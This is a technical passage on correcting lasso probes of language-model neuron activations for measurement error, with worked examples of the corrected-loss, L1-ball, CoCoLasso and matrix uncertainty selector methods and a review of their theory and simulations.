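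Repeated recordings can show how strongly the errors in any two neurons are correlated. The researcher estimates this correlation, r, by correlating the two neurons' differences across runs, then compares it with the correlation between their true values. If the true values have a correlation of 0.8 and the errors 0.6, the limit at 10,000 texts rises from 1.1 to 4.7 percent. If the errors are uncorrelated, the limits in the table apply.

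For averages over sampled tokens, how two neurons vary together within documents can differ a lot from how they vary together between documents. Two neurons that respond to French will both have high averages in French documents and low averages elsewhere. But within a French document, one may fire on articles and the other on accented letters, so their sampling errors may hardly correlate. In the earlier example of 512 consecutive tokens, the error variance was 0.29 times the signal variance. If the errors were uncorrelated and the true averages had a correlation of 0.8, the lasso would need a penalty of 0.47 to exclude the false neuron, eleven times the penalty needed for 10,000 texts.

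## Fitting a lasso that corrects for the noise

A penalty large enough to exclude a false neuron also excludes relevant neurons with smaller weights. A corrected lasso instead removes the effect of the noise from the loss, so the penalty only has to exclude chance correlations.

### The corrected loss

For any candidate weights b, the residual on the recorded activations is y − Wb = (y − Xb) − Ub. Classical, non-differential error averages to zero whatever X and y are, so on average the cross term between the two parts vanishes and only the squared size of Ub remains. Sørensen and colleagues state the result as

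E(‖y − Wb‖² | X, y) = ‖y − Xb‖² + n bᵀΣ_U b

The last term is the variance that noise adds to the probe's output, summed over the n texts. If the errors are independent and have equal variance, this term is the ridge penalty that Nouraie and colleagues describe.

To remove it, expand the lasso's loss. Apart from a constant, (1/2n)‖y − Wb‖² equals ½bᵀ(WᵀW/n)b − (Wᵀy/n)ᵀb. Noise biases only the first part, because classical error adds nothing to the covariance with the label. The corrected lasso therefore minimises

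½bᵀΓb − γᵀb + λ‖b‖₁, with Γ = WᵀW/n − Σ_U and γ = Wᵀy/n

Γ estimates Σ_X, the covariance matrix of the true covariates. Rescaling the columns of W requires rescaling the rows and columns of Σ_U by the same factors.

For neurons A and B, with true weights of 1 and 0, a correlation of 0.8 and independent errors of variance 0.25, the recorded variances are 1.25. Subtracting 0.25 from each gives the equations

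1.00 b_A + 0.80 b_B = 1

0.80 b_A + 1.00 b_B = 0.8

The solution is b_A = 1 and b_B = 0, compared with 0.661 and 0.217 before the correction. With a penalty, A's weight is 1 − λ and B's covariance with the residual is 0.8λ, which is less than λ, so B's weight stays at zero for every positive λ. The corrected lasso can also find neuron C, which is uncorrelated with both and has a true weight of 0.3. At λ = 0.1, it gives weights of 0.9 to A, 0.2 to C and zero to B. The naive lasso could not select A and C without B at any penalty.

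The result depends on subtracting the right amount. If the researcher subtracts 0.20 instead of 0.25, the weights are 0.886 and 0.086, and excluding B requires a penalty of 0.16. Subtracting too much is worse. If the researcher averages two recordings but still subtracts 0.25, the amount for a single recording, the weights become 1.87 and −0.80.

Even with an exact Σ_U, the correction removes only the average effect of the noise. The remaining random part makes chance correlations larger. If the label noise has σ = 1, an irrelevant neuron's chance covariance with the residual has a standard deviation of 1.25/√n in this example, compared with 1/√n for clean data. With 10,000 neurons and 10,000 texts, the penalty therefore has to rise from 0.043 to about 0.054.

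### Why the corrected loss can have no minimum

Suppose that in a small sample the corrected variances of A and B are both 1 and their corrected covariance is 1.1, which implies an impossible correlation of 1.1. Giving A a weight of c and B a weight of −c changes the quadratic part of the loss by ½c²(1 + 1 − 2.2) = −0.1c². The penalty and the linear part grow only in proportion to c, so the objective falls without limit as c grows.

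In matrix terms, Γ has a negative eigenvalue. This always happens when neurons outnumber texts and every combination of neurons contains some noise. WᵀW/n then has rank at most n, so at least p − n independent combinations of neurons are exactly zero on every recorded text, and subtracting the noise variance from zero leaves a negative number. Loh and Wainwright point out that with independent errors of variance t, Γ has p − n eigenvalues equal to −t. With 2,000 texts and the 10,240 neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 8,240 eigenvalues are negative for this reason.

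The problem can occur even when there are more texts than neurons. With only neurons A and B and 10 texts, the recorded difference between the two neurons varies less than expected from noise alone in roughly one sample in six.

If there are more neurons than texts and the errors are independent with variance t, adding a multiple of the identity matrix to Γ until no eigenvalue is negative undoes the correction. The smallest sufficient multiple is t, and Γ + tI is WᵀW/n, the matrix the naive lasso uses.

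### Confining the weights to a ball

Loh and Wainwright keep Γ as it is and require ‖b‖₁ to be at most a radius R, so the weights cannot grow without bound. Their method needs W, y and Σ_U, plus a penalty λ, the radius R and a number η that controls the step size.

1. Start from any weights inside the ball, such as zero.
2. Compute the gradient Γb − γ, divide it by η and subtract it from b.
3. Move every weight towards zero by λ/η, stopping at zero.
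4. If ‖b‖₁ now exceeds R, move all the weights towards zero by a further common amount, again stopping at zero, until ‖b‖₁ equals R.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

Setting η to at least the largest eigenvalue of Γ ensures that no step raises the objective. The loss is not convex inside the ball, so the procedure could in principle stop at a poor local minimum. Loh and Wainwright proved that, under conditions that include having enough texts for the number of relevant neurons, it quickly gets to within the statistical error of the best solution. When they ran it on a simulated problem, it reached the same weights from all 10 random starting points.

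The radius R is harder to set. The ball has to contain the true weights, whose total size is unknown, but the guarantees fail if it is too large. Datta and Zou (2015), in *CoCoLasso for High-Dimensional Error-in-Variables Regression*, tested this method by fitting a naive lasso and then trying 100 radii, from 1/500 of the naive weights' L1 norm to twice that norm. That range is wide enough for A and B, whose unpenalised naive weights sum to 0.878 instead of 1, but it may be too narrow for averages over a few tokens. At a reliability of 0.24, a single neuron's weight shrinks to 0.24 of its true value, so twice the naive norm is still less than half the true weight. Sørensen and colleagues also use a version without λ, in which R is the only tuning parameter.

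The procedure never has to store a p × p matrix, which is an advantage for large probes. The gradient requires only the product Γb, which equals Wᵀ(Wb)/n − Σ_U b. If the researcher estimated Σ_U from 1,000 difference vectors, collected in a matrix D, then Σ_U b is Dᵀ(Db)/2,000. With 20,000 texts and 10,240 neurons, each step takes about 430 million multiplications, which a modern processor does in well under a second.

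### Projecting the matrix with CoCoLasso

Datta and Zou's CoCoLasso (convex conditioned lasso) replaces Γ with a nearby matrix that has no negative eigenvalues. This makes the problem convex, so any lasso software can solve it. CoCoLasso needs the same Σ_U but has only one tuning parameter, λ.

1. Compute Γ and γ.
2. Find the matrix Γ₊ that has no negative eigenvalues and whose largest entrywise difference from Γ is as small as possible.
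3. Factor Γ₊ into W̃ᵀW̃/n, and solve W̃ᵀỹ = Wᵀy for ỹ.
4. Run an ordinary lasso of ỹ on W̃ over a range of penalties, without centring or rescaling the new columns.

In the example with an impossible correlation of 1.1, step 2 raises both variances to 1.05 and lowers the covariance to 1.05, so no entry changes by more than 0.05.

Step 4 minimises (1/2n)‖ỹ − W̃b‖² + λ‖b‖₁. Datta and Zou print the first factor as 1/n, but their definition of the estimator requires 1/2n. W̃ usually has p rows, so if the software divides the squared error by the number of rows, the researcher should multiply λ by n/p.

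A quicker way to remove negative eigenvalues is to set them to zero and keep the rest. When there are many more neurons than texts, this undoes most of the correction. For 10,240 neurons, 2,000 texts and independent errors of equal variance, it adds back an average of at least 80 percent of the noise variance that the researcher subtracted from each diagonal entry.

Minimising the largest entrywise change avoids this. The covariance matrix of the true activations has no negative eigenvalues, so it is one of the candidates in step 2, and Γ₊ is at least as close to Γ as that matrix is. Each entry of Γ₊ therefore differs from the true covariance by at most twice the largest entrywise error in Γ.

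Datta and Zou find Γ₊ with an algorithm that alternates between raising low eigenvalues and pulling the entries back towards Γ. They keep every eigenvalue above a small positive number, which also guarantees that step 3 has a solution.

### Widening the constraint

The matrix uncertainty selector of Rosenbaum and Tsybakov doesn't need Σ_U. It builds on the Dantzig selector, a close relative of the lasso that finds the smallest ‖b‖₁ for which no neuron's covariance with the residual exceeds a limit ε. With noisy recordings, the true weights often break that limit, because the residual contains −Uβ and so do the recordings. Rosenbaum and Tsybakov widen the limit in proportion to the total weight:

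minimise ‖b‖₁ subject to ‖Wᵀ(y − Wb)/n‖_∞ ≤ (1 + δ)δ‖b‖₁ + ε

The left-hand side is the largest absolute covariance between any neuron and the residual. The number δ bounds the absolute value of every entry of U when the true activations are scaled to variance one. Uβ is therefore at most δ‖β‖₁ on any text, which is enough to show that the true weights satisfy the constraint.

1. Put the neurons on a common scale, with true variances close to one.
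2. Choose a range of values for δ, and for each one set ε slightly above (1 + δ)σ√(2 ln p/n).
3. Solve the problem for each δ.
4. Plot the number of selected neurons against δ, and choose a value where the curve has flattened out.

The problem as written isn't convex, although Rosenbaum and Tsybakov call it that, because ‖b‖₁ also appears on the right-hand side of the constraint. But a linear program gives the same answer. It minimises a number u such that ‖b‖₁ ≤ u and the largest covariance is at most (1 + δ)δu + ε. At the solution, u equals ‖b‖₁.

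δ works better as a tuning parameter than as a literal bound on the errors, because the bound is very loose for random noise. With 10,000 texts and 10,000 neurons there are 100 million errors, and if they are normal, the largest is nearly six standard deviations from zero. An error variance of only 1 percent then requires a δ of about 0.57, which shrinks the weight of a lone relevant neuron from its true value of 1 to about a half.

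A more basic limitation is that the method doesn't subtract anything to correct for the noise. For any δ, its solution also solves the ordinary Dantzig selector on the noisy data, with ε replaced by the final value of the right-hand side. Changing δ therefore only changes how strict the naive method is, and no δ selects A and C without B.

Rosenbaum and Tsybakov's follow-up, *Improved Matrix Uncertainty Selector* (2011), compensates for the noise variance, assuming independent errors with mean zero. Its error bounds shrink roughly as 1/√n, whereas the original selector's bounds do not shrink as the sample grows and are small only if the noise is small.

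| Method | What it needs to know about the noise | Tuning parameters | Heaviest computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loh and Wainwright | Σ_U | λ and R | Multiplying by W at each step |
| CoCoLasso | Σ_U | λ | Repeated eigendecompositions of a p × p matrix |
| Matrix uncertainty selector | A bound δ on the errors | δ and ε | A linear program for each δ |

These are still the standard choices. The May 2026 review by Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague compares them for noisy lasso problems. The newest estimator it describes is a 2025 extension of the matrix uncertainty selector to other kinds of labels. The review used the R package hdme for the L1-ball method and the matrix uncertainty selector, and the package BDCoCoLasso for CoCoLasso.

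### Choosing the penalty by cross-validation

Cross-validation fits the probe on part of the data for each λ and picks the λ whose probe best predicts the held-out part. With noisy activations, the held-out error contains the same extra term as the training loss, bᵀΣ_U b per text. Cross-validation therefore favours weights that predict well from the noisy activations, even if a corrected lasso produced the candidate weights.

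For A and B, the correct weights of 1 and 0 have an expected squared error of σ² + 0.25 on noisy held-out texts. The naive weights of 0.661 and 0.217 have an error of only σ² + 0.165, so ordinary cross-validation prefers them. Subtracting bᵀΣ_U b changes the errors to σ² and σ² + 0.044, which puts the correct weights first. (If the only aim is to predict labels from equally noisy activations, ordinary cross-validation is right.)

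The subtraction alone isn't safe, because the held-out texts have their own corrected matrix, Γ_k for fold k, and it can also have negative eigenvalues. A candidate with large weights in a bad direction could then get an arbitrarily good score. Datta and Zou project this matrix too, and choose the λ that minimises

Σ_k [b_kᵀ(Γ_k)₊b_k − 2γ_kᵀb_k]

Here b_k is the vector of CoCoLasso weights fitted without fold k, and γ_k is the covariance between the features and the label in the held-out texts. With five folds, the analysis takes 11 projections: five for training, five for testing and one for the final fit. Each projection can be reused for every value of λ.

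The corrected score still measures how well the probe predicts, now from clean activations, so the chosen λ is better treated as a lower limit when the aim is to identify neurons.

### Missing values and proportional errors

Some errors multiply the activation instead of adding to it, so that W = XM for each entry, where M is a random factor independent of X and the label. The average of W_jW_k is then the average of X_jX_k times the average of M_jM_k, and division replaces subtraction:

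Γ_jk = (WᵀW/n)_jk / E(M_jM_k) and γ_j = (Wᵀy/n)_j / E(M_j)

Values missing at random are a special case in which M is one for a recorded value and zero for a missing one. The researcher centres each neuron using its recorded values and fills the gaps with zeros. If neuron j is missing in a share r_j of texts, independently of the other neurons, the divisor is 1 − r_j for its variance and for its covariance with the label. The divisor for its covariance with neuron k is (1 − r_j)(1 − r_k), since both values must be present. If each neuron is missing in 20 percent of texts, the divisors are 0.8 and 0.64.

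This does not work for files that store only the largest activations of each text. In those files, whether a value is missing depends on the value itself, which no constant divisor can correct for.

For proportional errors, such as floating-point rounding, the researcher has to divide the average square of the uncentred activations by E(M²) before subtracting the squared mean. Suppose a neuron has a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a random relative error of 1 percent. The error variance is 0.01² × 100.25, or about 0.01, which is 4 percent of the true variance. Dividing the variance of the centred data by E(M²), which is 1.0001 here, would remove almost none of this error.

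The divided matrix can also have negative eigenvalues, so the fit still needs an L1-ball constraint or a projection. *Linear Shrinkage Convexification of Penalized Linear Regression With Missing Data* (2024) uses linear shrinkage to make the loss convex. In its usual form, linear shrinkage mixes the matrix with a multiple of the identity. This acts as a ridge penalty, so it can make the probe select correlated false neurons again.

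### Thousands of neurons

CoCoLasso's projection is the bottleneck for a large probe. Each iteration computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a p × p matrix, which takes roughly 10p³ operations. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, one iteration takes about 10 seconds on hardware that sustains a trillion operations per second. If a projection takes 100 iterations, the 11 projections for five-fold cross-validation take a little over three hours. For a probe on all 34 layers, the matrix would take up 970 gigabytes in double precision, and a single iteration would take about five days.

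Screening the neurons first, for instance by keeping the 1,000 that correlate most strongly with the label, makes each iteration about a thousand times faster, but it can remove relevant neurons. Suppose A has a true weight of 1, and neuron D has a true weight of −0.8 and a correlation of 0.8 with A. D's covariance with the label is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so screening drops it. The best weight for A in the reduced probe is then 0.36, and no correction for noise can restore the original weights. Any other neuron that correlates with D may gain a nonzero weight in its place.

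Screening by correlation also disadvantages noisy neurons, because noise multiplies a neuron's correlation with the label by the square root of its reliability. Dividing each correlation by that square root removes the disadvantage. Screening with a naive lasso at a small penalty accounts for the other neurons and would usually keep D. It can still drop a relevant neuron whose naive weight is near zero, as B's is when its true weight is about −0.33. Any irrelevant neurons it keeps do little harm, because the corrected lasso can remove them later.

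If the researcher screens and fits on the same texts, the irrelevant neurons that survive screening are those with the largest chance correlations. The penalty should then use the original number of neurons, which gives √(2 ln 10,240) = 4.30 instead of √(2 ln 1,000) = 3.72. Alternatively, the researcher can screen on one half of the texts and fit on the other.

Another option is to project blocks of neurons separately, since ten blocks of 1,024 neurons take a hundredth of the time of one block of 10,240. This is harmless if neither the activations nor the errors correlate across blocks. But if A and B fall into different blocks and the researcher sets their covariance to zero, the fit cannot attribute B's covariance with the label to A, and B gets a weight of 0.8. That is far worse than the naive lasso's 0.217, so correlated neurons belong in the same block.

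Fitting a separate probe to each layer avoids these invented zeros but changes what the probe estimates. A neuron with zero true weight in a probe of the whole network can have a nonzero true weight in a probe of its own layer, because it is a proxy for relevant neurons in other layers. For a probe of the whole network, the L1-ball method is more practical because it never forms the matrix.

### Errors shared across examples

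If each row of W is a token instead of a document, rows from the same document can share errors. Rudelson and Zhou (2017), in *Errors-in-variables models with dependent measurements*, study a version of this problem in which a covariate's errors can depend on one another across examples, but the errors of different covariates are independent. One of their examples is a seasonal effect on the blood pressures of a group of patients. They subtract a single average error variance, τ, from every diagonal entry of WᵀW/n and then fit the lasso inside an L1 ball.

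Their method can estimate τ from one recording by subtracting the average true variance from the average recorded variance. But the researcher has to know the average true variance already, because one recording isn't enough to separate it from the noise. Otherwise, the researcher needs repeated recordings, which also give the individual error variances.

A single τ also fits few sets of neurons well. If only A is noisy, with an error variance of 0.25, then τ is 0.125 and the weights of A and B are 0.68 and 0.29. The naive weights are 0.59 and 0.33, so B keeps most of its false weight. The assumption of independence between neurons also doesn't fit averages over sampled tokens. For these, a full Σ_U from repeated samples is a better input.

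Shared errors don't bias the subtraction, because WᵀW/n has the expected value Σ_X + Σ_U no matter how the rows depend on one another. But dependent rows carry less information, so chance correlations are larger than they would be with the same number of independent rows. If 20,000 tokens come from 400 documents and everything is nearly constant within a document, the effective sample size is about 400. With 10,240 neurons and σ = 1, the penalty for clean data then rises from 0.03 to 0.21. Most neurons vary a good deal within a document, so the appropriate penalty will usually lie between these two values. In cross-validation, all tokens from a document should go into the same fold. Otherwise the held-out tokens share errors with the training tokens, and a probe can score better by fitting those errors.

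## Whether the corrections restore the right neurons and signs

In a large enough sample, the corrections restore the right neurons and signs, provided the lasso would have found them from exact recordings. Sørensen and colleagues proved this for the corrected lasso, and Datta and Zou proved it for CoCoLasso. The results are much less encouraging in the simulations, which use only 100 or 200 observations.

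### What the theorems guarantee

Subtracting the error covariance removes the leftover signal that makes the naive lasso select correlated false neurons. As the sample grows, the corrected matrix Γ approaches Σ_X and γ approaches Σ_X β, so the neurons' covariances with the corrected residual, γ − Γβ, tend to zero at the true weights. Without the correction, they tend to −Σ_U β, and collecting more texts does not remove this error.

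The correction leaves only the penalty's effect, as with clean data. The measurement error condition no longer applies, but the irrepresentable condition on the true covariates still does.

Sørensen and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed number of neurons and a shrinking λ, as does their theorem for the naive lasso. Their 2012 preprint stated it for any local optimum. The journal version also requires the solution to lie strictly inside the L1 ball, because the equations used in the proof do not describe solutions on the boundary. This excludes the version of the method that they simulated, which has no λ and relies on the ball alone. When neurons outnumber texts and the neurons' errors are independent, that version's solution is always on the boundary.

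Datta and Zou let the number of neurons grow with the sample, which suits probes better. Their theorem requires:

- an error covariance accurate enough that every entry of the corrected matrix is close to the truth;
- relevant neurons that are not exact linear combinations of one another;
- a strict form of the irrepresentable condition, in which the absolute values of the coefficients sum to less than one;
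- a sample that grows faster than s² ln p, where s is the number of relevant neurons;
- relevant weights much larger than s√(ln p/n), by a factor that increases with the noise.

The strict form ignores signs. In the earlier example of a neuron that correlates at 0.6 with two relevant neurons of opposite sign, the signed total is zero but the absolute total is 1.2. The theorem does not cover this case, although the lasso can select correctly in it.

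For 10,240 neurons, s² ln p is about 920 with 10 relevant neurons, 23,000 with 50 and 92,000 with 100. These values show how quickly the required sample size grows, but they are not sample sizes themselves because the theorem leaves out the constants. The sets of 45 to 62 coordinates that Blicharz and Grunwald found would give values between 18,000 and 35,000.

The dependence on s is a worst case, in which the errors in the corrected covariances all push in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel. For an irrelevant neuron that is uncorrelated with the relevant ones, and independent errors of variance t, the chance covariance with the corrected residual has a standard deviation of

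√((1 + t)(σ² + t‖β‖₂²)/n)

where ‖β‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights. With ten weights of 1, σ = 1 and t = 0.25, this is 2.09/√n, compared with 1/√n for clean data. Even with a perfectly known error covariance, the researcher needs about 4.4 times as many texts to use the same penalty.

### Simulations with 100 observations

Sørensen and colleagues ran 200 simulations for each setting, each with 100 observations of 500 covariates, and gave the corrected lasso the true error covariance. They drew the relevant weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 and added very little noise to the response (σ = 0.1). In the block design, the covariates form ten groups of 50, and the correlation is 0.8 between neighbours and declines with distance. The table gives the average numbers of true and false selections.

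| Relevant covariates | Error variance | Clean lasso, true / false | Naive lasso, true / false | Corrected lasso, true / false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, uncorrelated | 0.2 | 5.0 / 5.2 | 4.2 / 24.8 | 4.1 / 17.6 |
| 5, uncorrelated | 0.4 | 5.0 / 5.2 | 3.8 / 23.1 | 3.6 / 11.8 |
| 10, uncorrelated | 0.2 | 9.8 / 4.8 | 7.5 / 34.3 | 7.2 / 19.8 |
| 10, in blocks | 0.2 | 9.7 / 11.1 | 7.0 / 41.9 | 6.1 / 17.3 |
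| 10, in blocks | 0.4 | 9.7 / 11.1 | 6.4 / 43.9 | 4.4 / 11.4 |

The correction reduced false selections by 24 to 74 percent across all the settings tested, but false covariates still outnumbered true ones by more than two to one in every row. It never found more true covariates than the naive lasso, and in the last row it found two fewer.

The first three rows provide little evidence about the measurement error condition. The condition holds when neither the covariates nor their errors are correlated, so the naive lasso would also select correctly in a large sample. Its false selections in these rows come from chance correlations and a small penalty. Only the block design tests whether the correction removes the leftover signal that false covariates pick up.

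True covariates are missed because measurement error adds to the response noise. With five relevant covariates, the squared weights sum to about 20, so an error variance of 0.2 adds about 4 to a response noise variance of 0.01. By the formula above, this raises the penalty needed to exclude chance correlations from 0.035 to about 0.77. Roughly 30 percent of the weights in this simulation are smaller than that, and knowing the average effect of the noise does not recover the lost information.

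### Two methods that err in opposite directions

Datta and Zou compared CoCoLasso with the L1-ball method on 100 observations of 250 covariates, three of them relevant. Adjacent covariates had a correlation of 0.5, which halved with each further step apart. At an error standard deviation of 0.75, the median CoCoLasso fit selected all three relevant covariates and 11 false ones, while the L1-ball method selected all three and only three false ones. At 1.25, CoCoLasso selected all three and 10 false ones, while the L1-ball method selected two and no false ones.

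When every pair of covariates had a correlation of 0.5 instead, both methods missed a true covariate even at the lowest noise level, and CoCoLasso's false selections rose from 14 to 21 as the noise increased. Datta and Zou describe CoCoLasso's performance as superior, and its prediction error was lower throughout. But the L1-ball method selected fewer covariates, which would often be better for someone who wants to name neurons. The tables don't include a lasso fitted to clean data or an uncorrected lasso fitted to noisy data, so readers can't tell from them how much of the measurement error's effect either method removed.

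Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague included both in their May 2026 review. They ran 1,000 simulations, each with 200 observations of 5,000 covariates. The relevant covariates had weights of 2, and the known error variance was 0.75, which gives a reliability ratio of 0.57.

| Method | 5 relevant, true / false | 10 relevant, true / false |
|---|---|---|
| Clean lasso | 5 / 3 | 10 / 15 |
| Naive lasso | 5 / 29 | 5 / 24 |
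| L1-ball corrected lasso | 5 / 4 | 3 / 5 |
| CoCoLasso | 5 / 40 | 7 / 31 |
| Matrix uncertainty selector | 5 / 10 | 5 / 13 |

The L1-ball method came close to the clean lasso when five covariates were relevant, but it missed seven when ten were relevant. CoCoLasso found more true covariates than any other method that used the noisy data, but it made more false selections than the naive lasso in both settings. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague conclude that the corrections "consistently improve upon their naive counterparts", which these results do not support. The results fit better with their more specific advice to use the L1-ball method or the matrix uncertainty selector when very few covariates are relevant, and CoCoLasso when more are.

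The L1-ball method probably produces short lists partly because of its geometry. Where Γ has negative eigenvalues, the loss curves downwards, which pushes the solution towards the corners and edges of the ball, where most weights are zero. More noise means more negative curvature, which would explain why the method selected fewer covariates, both true and false, as the noise increased in both earlier simulations. A short list from this method therefore does not indicate that the noise was small.

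### Penalties chosen for prediction

The clean lasso also makes many false selections in these tables, with 5 false and 5 true in the first simulation and 15 false and 10 true in the last. These occur even without measurement error because cross-validation chose the penalty for prediction. Corrected cross-validation also chooses the penalty for prediction, so it doesn't remove this source of false selections.

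A common alternative is the one-standard-error rule, one of two options that Nghiem and Potgieter describe for their own method. It uses a stricter penalty whose estimated prediction error is within one standard error of the minimum. This selects fewer neurons, but the choice still depends on prediction error. A penalty based on the chance correlations, such as √(2 ln p) times the standard deviation in the formula above, follows the theorems more closely but requires estimates of σ and the total squared weight.

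The tuning rule also makes the comparisons hard to interpret, because none of these tables shows the methods at equal numbers of selections. A naive lasso with a stricter penalty might match a corrected one in the uncorrelated designs, where noise creates no systematic false selection.

The simulations also don't test the theorems' hardest condition, the irrepresentable condition, because it holds in every design above. In a design where correlation falls by a constant factor r with each step of distance, an irrelevant covariate that lies a steps from one relevant covariate and b steps from another has an absolute total of (rᵃ + rᵇ)/(1 + rᵃ⁺ᵇ), which is always below one. Datta and Zou's equal correlations of 0.5 give a total of 0.75. However, the simulations have too few observations. The theorem requires the ratio of s² ln p to the number of observations to tend to zero, and in these simulations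 it is between 0.5 and 6.

### Correlated neurons

Real neurons may not satisfy the irrepresentable condition. With ten relevant neurons, positive weights and a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of neurons, Sørensen and colleagues' formula for equal correlations gives a total of 8/8.2, or 0.976, even without noise.

The condition still holds, but narrowly. If one irrelevant neuron correlates at 0.83 with each of the ten instead of 0.80, its total is 8.3/8.2 = 1.01, and the lasso will select it even from exact recordings, however large the sample. The corrected lasso will select it too, because a correction can at best reproduce the result from exact recordings. Cavus and colleagues found high correlations, so totals this close to one are a realistic concern.

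Even at exactly 0.976, the small margin is expensive. With 10,240 neurons, sampling variation alone pushes some irrelevant neuron's total above one unless there are at least 8,300 texts or so. If every neuron also has independent noise of variance 0.25 and the ten true weights are 1, the corrected lasso needs about 19,000. With 100,000 texts, the penalty has to be roughly 0.27 for exact recordings and 0.77 for corrected ones. (These figures use a normal approximation with σ = 1.)

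This large penalty does less harm than it would with uncorrelated neurons. The ten neurons share the shrinkage, so each weight shrinks by 0.77/8.2, or about 0.09. If five of the ten weights were negative, the signed total would be zero and a much smaller penalty would work, but each weight would shrink by five times the penalty. Whether correlation prevents the lasso from selecting the right neurons therefore depends on the signs of the weights, which the researcher does not know in advance.

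Correlation also makes the correction unstable. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague fitted an unpenalised corrected regression to 100 covariates with neighbouring correlations of 0.9, an error variance of 0.75 and 500 observations. Its median prediction error was about 50,000, compared with 2 for ordinary least squares on the exact covariates. Adding a ridge penalty removed the instability. Refitting a corrected probe on a large set of correlated neurons should therefore include some penalty.

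### Penalties that level off

Some penalties level off for large weights, which avoids the shrinkage that makes the lasso need the irrepresentable condition. The minimax concave penalty (MCP) has slope λ at zero, like the lasso, but its slope falls steadily to zero at |b| = cλ, where the researcher sets c, so it does not shrink weights larger than that. The smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty (SCAD) also levels off, but it keeps the lasso's slope for small weights before the slope starts to fall.

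Loh and Wainwright (2014), in *Support recovery without incoherence*, proved that such penalties can select the right variables without the irrepresentable condition. For MCP, this requires that 1/c be smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_X and that every relevant weight be large enough to reach the flat part of the penalty. With enough data, the solution is then unique and equals the unpenalised fit on the true set of variables.

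In the earlier French example, a neuron with a true weight of zero correlates at 0.6 with each of two relevant neurons, which are uncorrelated with each other, and the lasso always selects it. The smallest eigenvalue of the three neurons' covariance matrix is 0.15, so c = 7 is large enough. At λ = 0.05, MCP leaves out the zero-weight neuron if both relevant weights exceed about 0.4, plus an allowance for chance.

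MCP can help even without a noise correction. In the earlier example with independent errors in A and B, the naive lasso needs a penalty of 0.444 to exclude B. Under MCP with c = 2.3, A keeps its full least-squares weight of 0.8, and B's covariance with the residual is 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16. Unlike the naive lasso, MCP can therefore select A and neuron C (true weight 0.3) without B, at any λ between 0.16 and 0.3. But A's weight is still attenuated, and MCP excludes any relevant neuron weaker than 0.16.

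Combining MCP with the corrected loss should remove both problems in a large sample. Loh and Wainwright write out their noisy-covariate result only for the L1 penalty, and describe the combination as a hybrid of their two arguments.

The eigenvalue condition is hard to meet with real activations. If two neurons have a correlation of 0.95, the smallest eigenvalue is at most 0.05, so c must exceed 20 and the penalty levels off only beyond 20λ, which is a weight of 0.6 at λ = 0.03. In a layer with thousands of neurons, the smallest eigenvalue may be close to zero, and then the theorem gives no useful guarantee. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Loh and Wainwright report many experiments in which selection still worked when the condition failed.

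*Numerical Characterization of Support Recovery in Sparse Regression with Correlated Design* (2021) found that every method it tested, including non-convex penalties, selected covariates less accurately beyond a transition point set by the signal-to-noise ratio and the covariance of the covariates. SCAD, a non-convex penalty, did best overall when its strength was chosen with an empirical Bayes method or the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a fixed penalty for each selected covariate instead of estimating prediction error.

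### A misjudged error covariance

The theorems assume that the researcher subtracts the correct error variance. The table shows what happens to A and B when the estimate of that variance is wrong by a factor of two.

| Variance subtracted | Weight of A | Weight of B | Penalty that excludes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0.661 | 0.217 | 0.444 |
| 0.125 (half) | 0.775 | 0.160 | 0.308 |
| 0.25 (correct) | 1 | 0 | Any |
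| 0.5 (double) | No minimum | No minimum | Depends on the method |

Subtracting half the noise variance removes only about a quarter of B's false weight. Subtracting twice the noise variance leaves variances of 0.75 and a covariance of 0.80. These imply a correlation of 1.07, which is impossible, and the loss has no minimum even with infinitely many texts. In this case, the L1-ball method with R = 2 and λ = 0.1 gives A a weight of 1.58 and B a weight of −0.42. CoCoLasso changes all the entries of the covariance matrix to 0.775. It then gives B zero weight if λ is at least 0.1, and A's weight is 1.16 at λ = 0.1. At smaller values of λ, the weights become very large.

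At a penalty of 0.054, which suits 10,000 texts and 10,000 neurons, the probe excludes B as long as the researcher subtracts between about 0.236 and 0.364. The estimate can therefore be up to 6 percent too low or 46 percent too high. Repeated recordings of 1,000 texts give a standard error of 4.5 percent, which is barely small enough for the 6 percent limit, so a slight overestimate is safer in this example.

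That advice fails when the neurons are more highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.95, B enters the probe if the estimate is about 1.2 percent too low, and the loss has no minimum if the estimate is more than 20 percent too high. Reducing the standard error to 1.2 percent takes about 14,000 repeated texts.

Ignoring correlations between errors can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose the errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.6, as they might if both neurons are averaged over the same sampled tokens, but the researcher subtracts a diagonal error covariance matrix. The corrected variances are 1, as they should be, but the covariance stays at 0.95 when it should be 0.80. At λ = 0.054, B's weight is −0.46, compared with 0.05 for the naive lasso. A penalty above 0.077 would exclude B, but the researcher couldn't tell from the output that one was needed. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague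 caution that their recommendations assume a known, diagonal error covariance. Averages over tokens will rarely meet that assumption.

There are few options for correction without an estimate of the error covariance Σ_U. *Regularized M-estimators with nonconvexity* (2013) described how to construct a corrected estimator without one as an open question. Sørensen and colleagues mention a method by Chen and Caramanis that recovers the right set without knowing the error covariance, but it assumes independent covariates, for which noise causes no systematic false selection even without correction.

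### Correcting an error that needs no correction

Subtracting the error variance can also make a correct probe wrong. Under Berkson error, the weights on the recorded values are already correct. Suppose the recorded values of A and B have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the true values add independent Berkson errors of variance 0.25. The uncorrected weights are 1 for A and 0 for B. Subtracting 0.25 from each variance gives the same invalid covariance matrix as the doubled estimate in the table, and the loss no longer has a minimum. For a neuron fitted by itself, the subtraction would raise the weight from 1 to 1/0.75 = 1.33.

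This could easily happen with activations stored as bin averages. A researcher who compares the stored values with the originals will find that the differences have positive variance, as they would under classical error, and may subtract that variance. The slope check for classical error can also be run with the variables swapped. If regressing the more accurate values on the recorded ones gives a slope of one, the error is Berkson and the loss needs no correction.

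### From simulated covariates to activations

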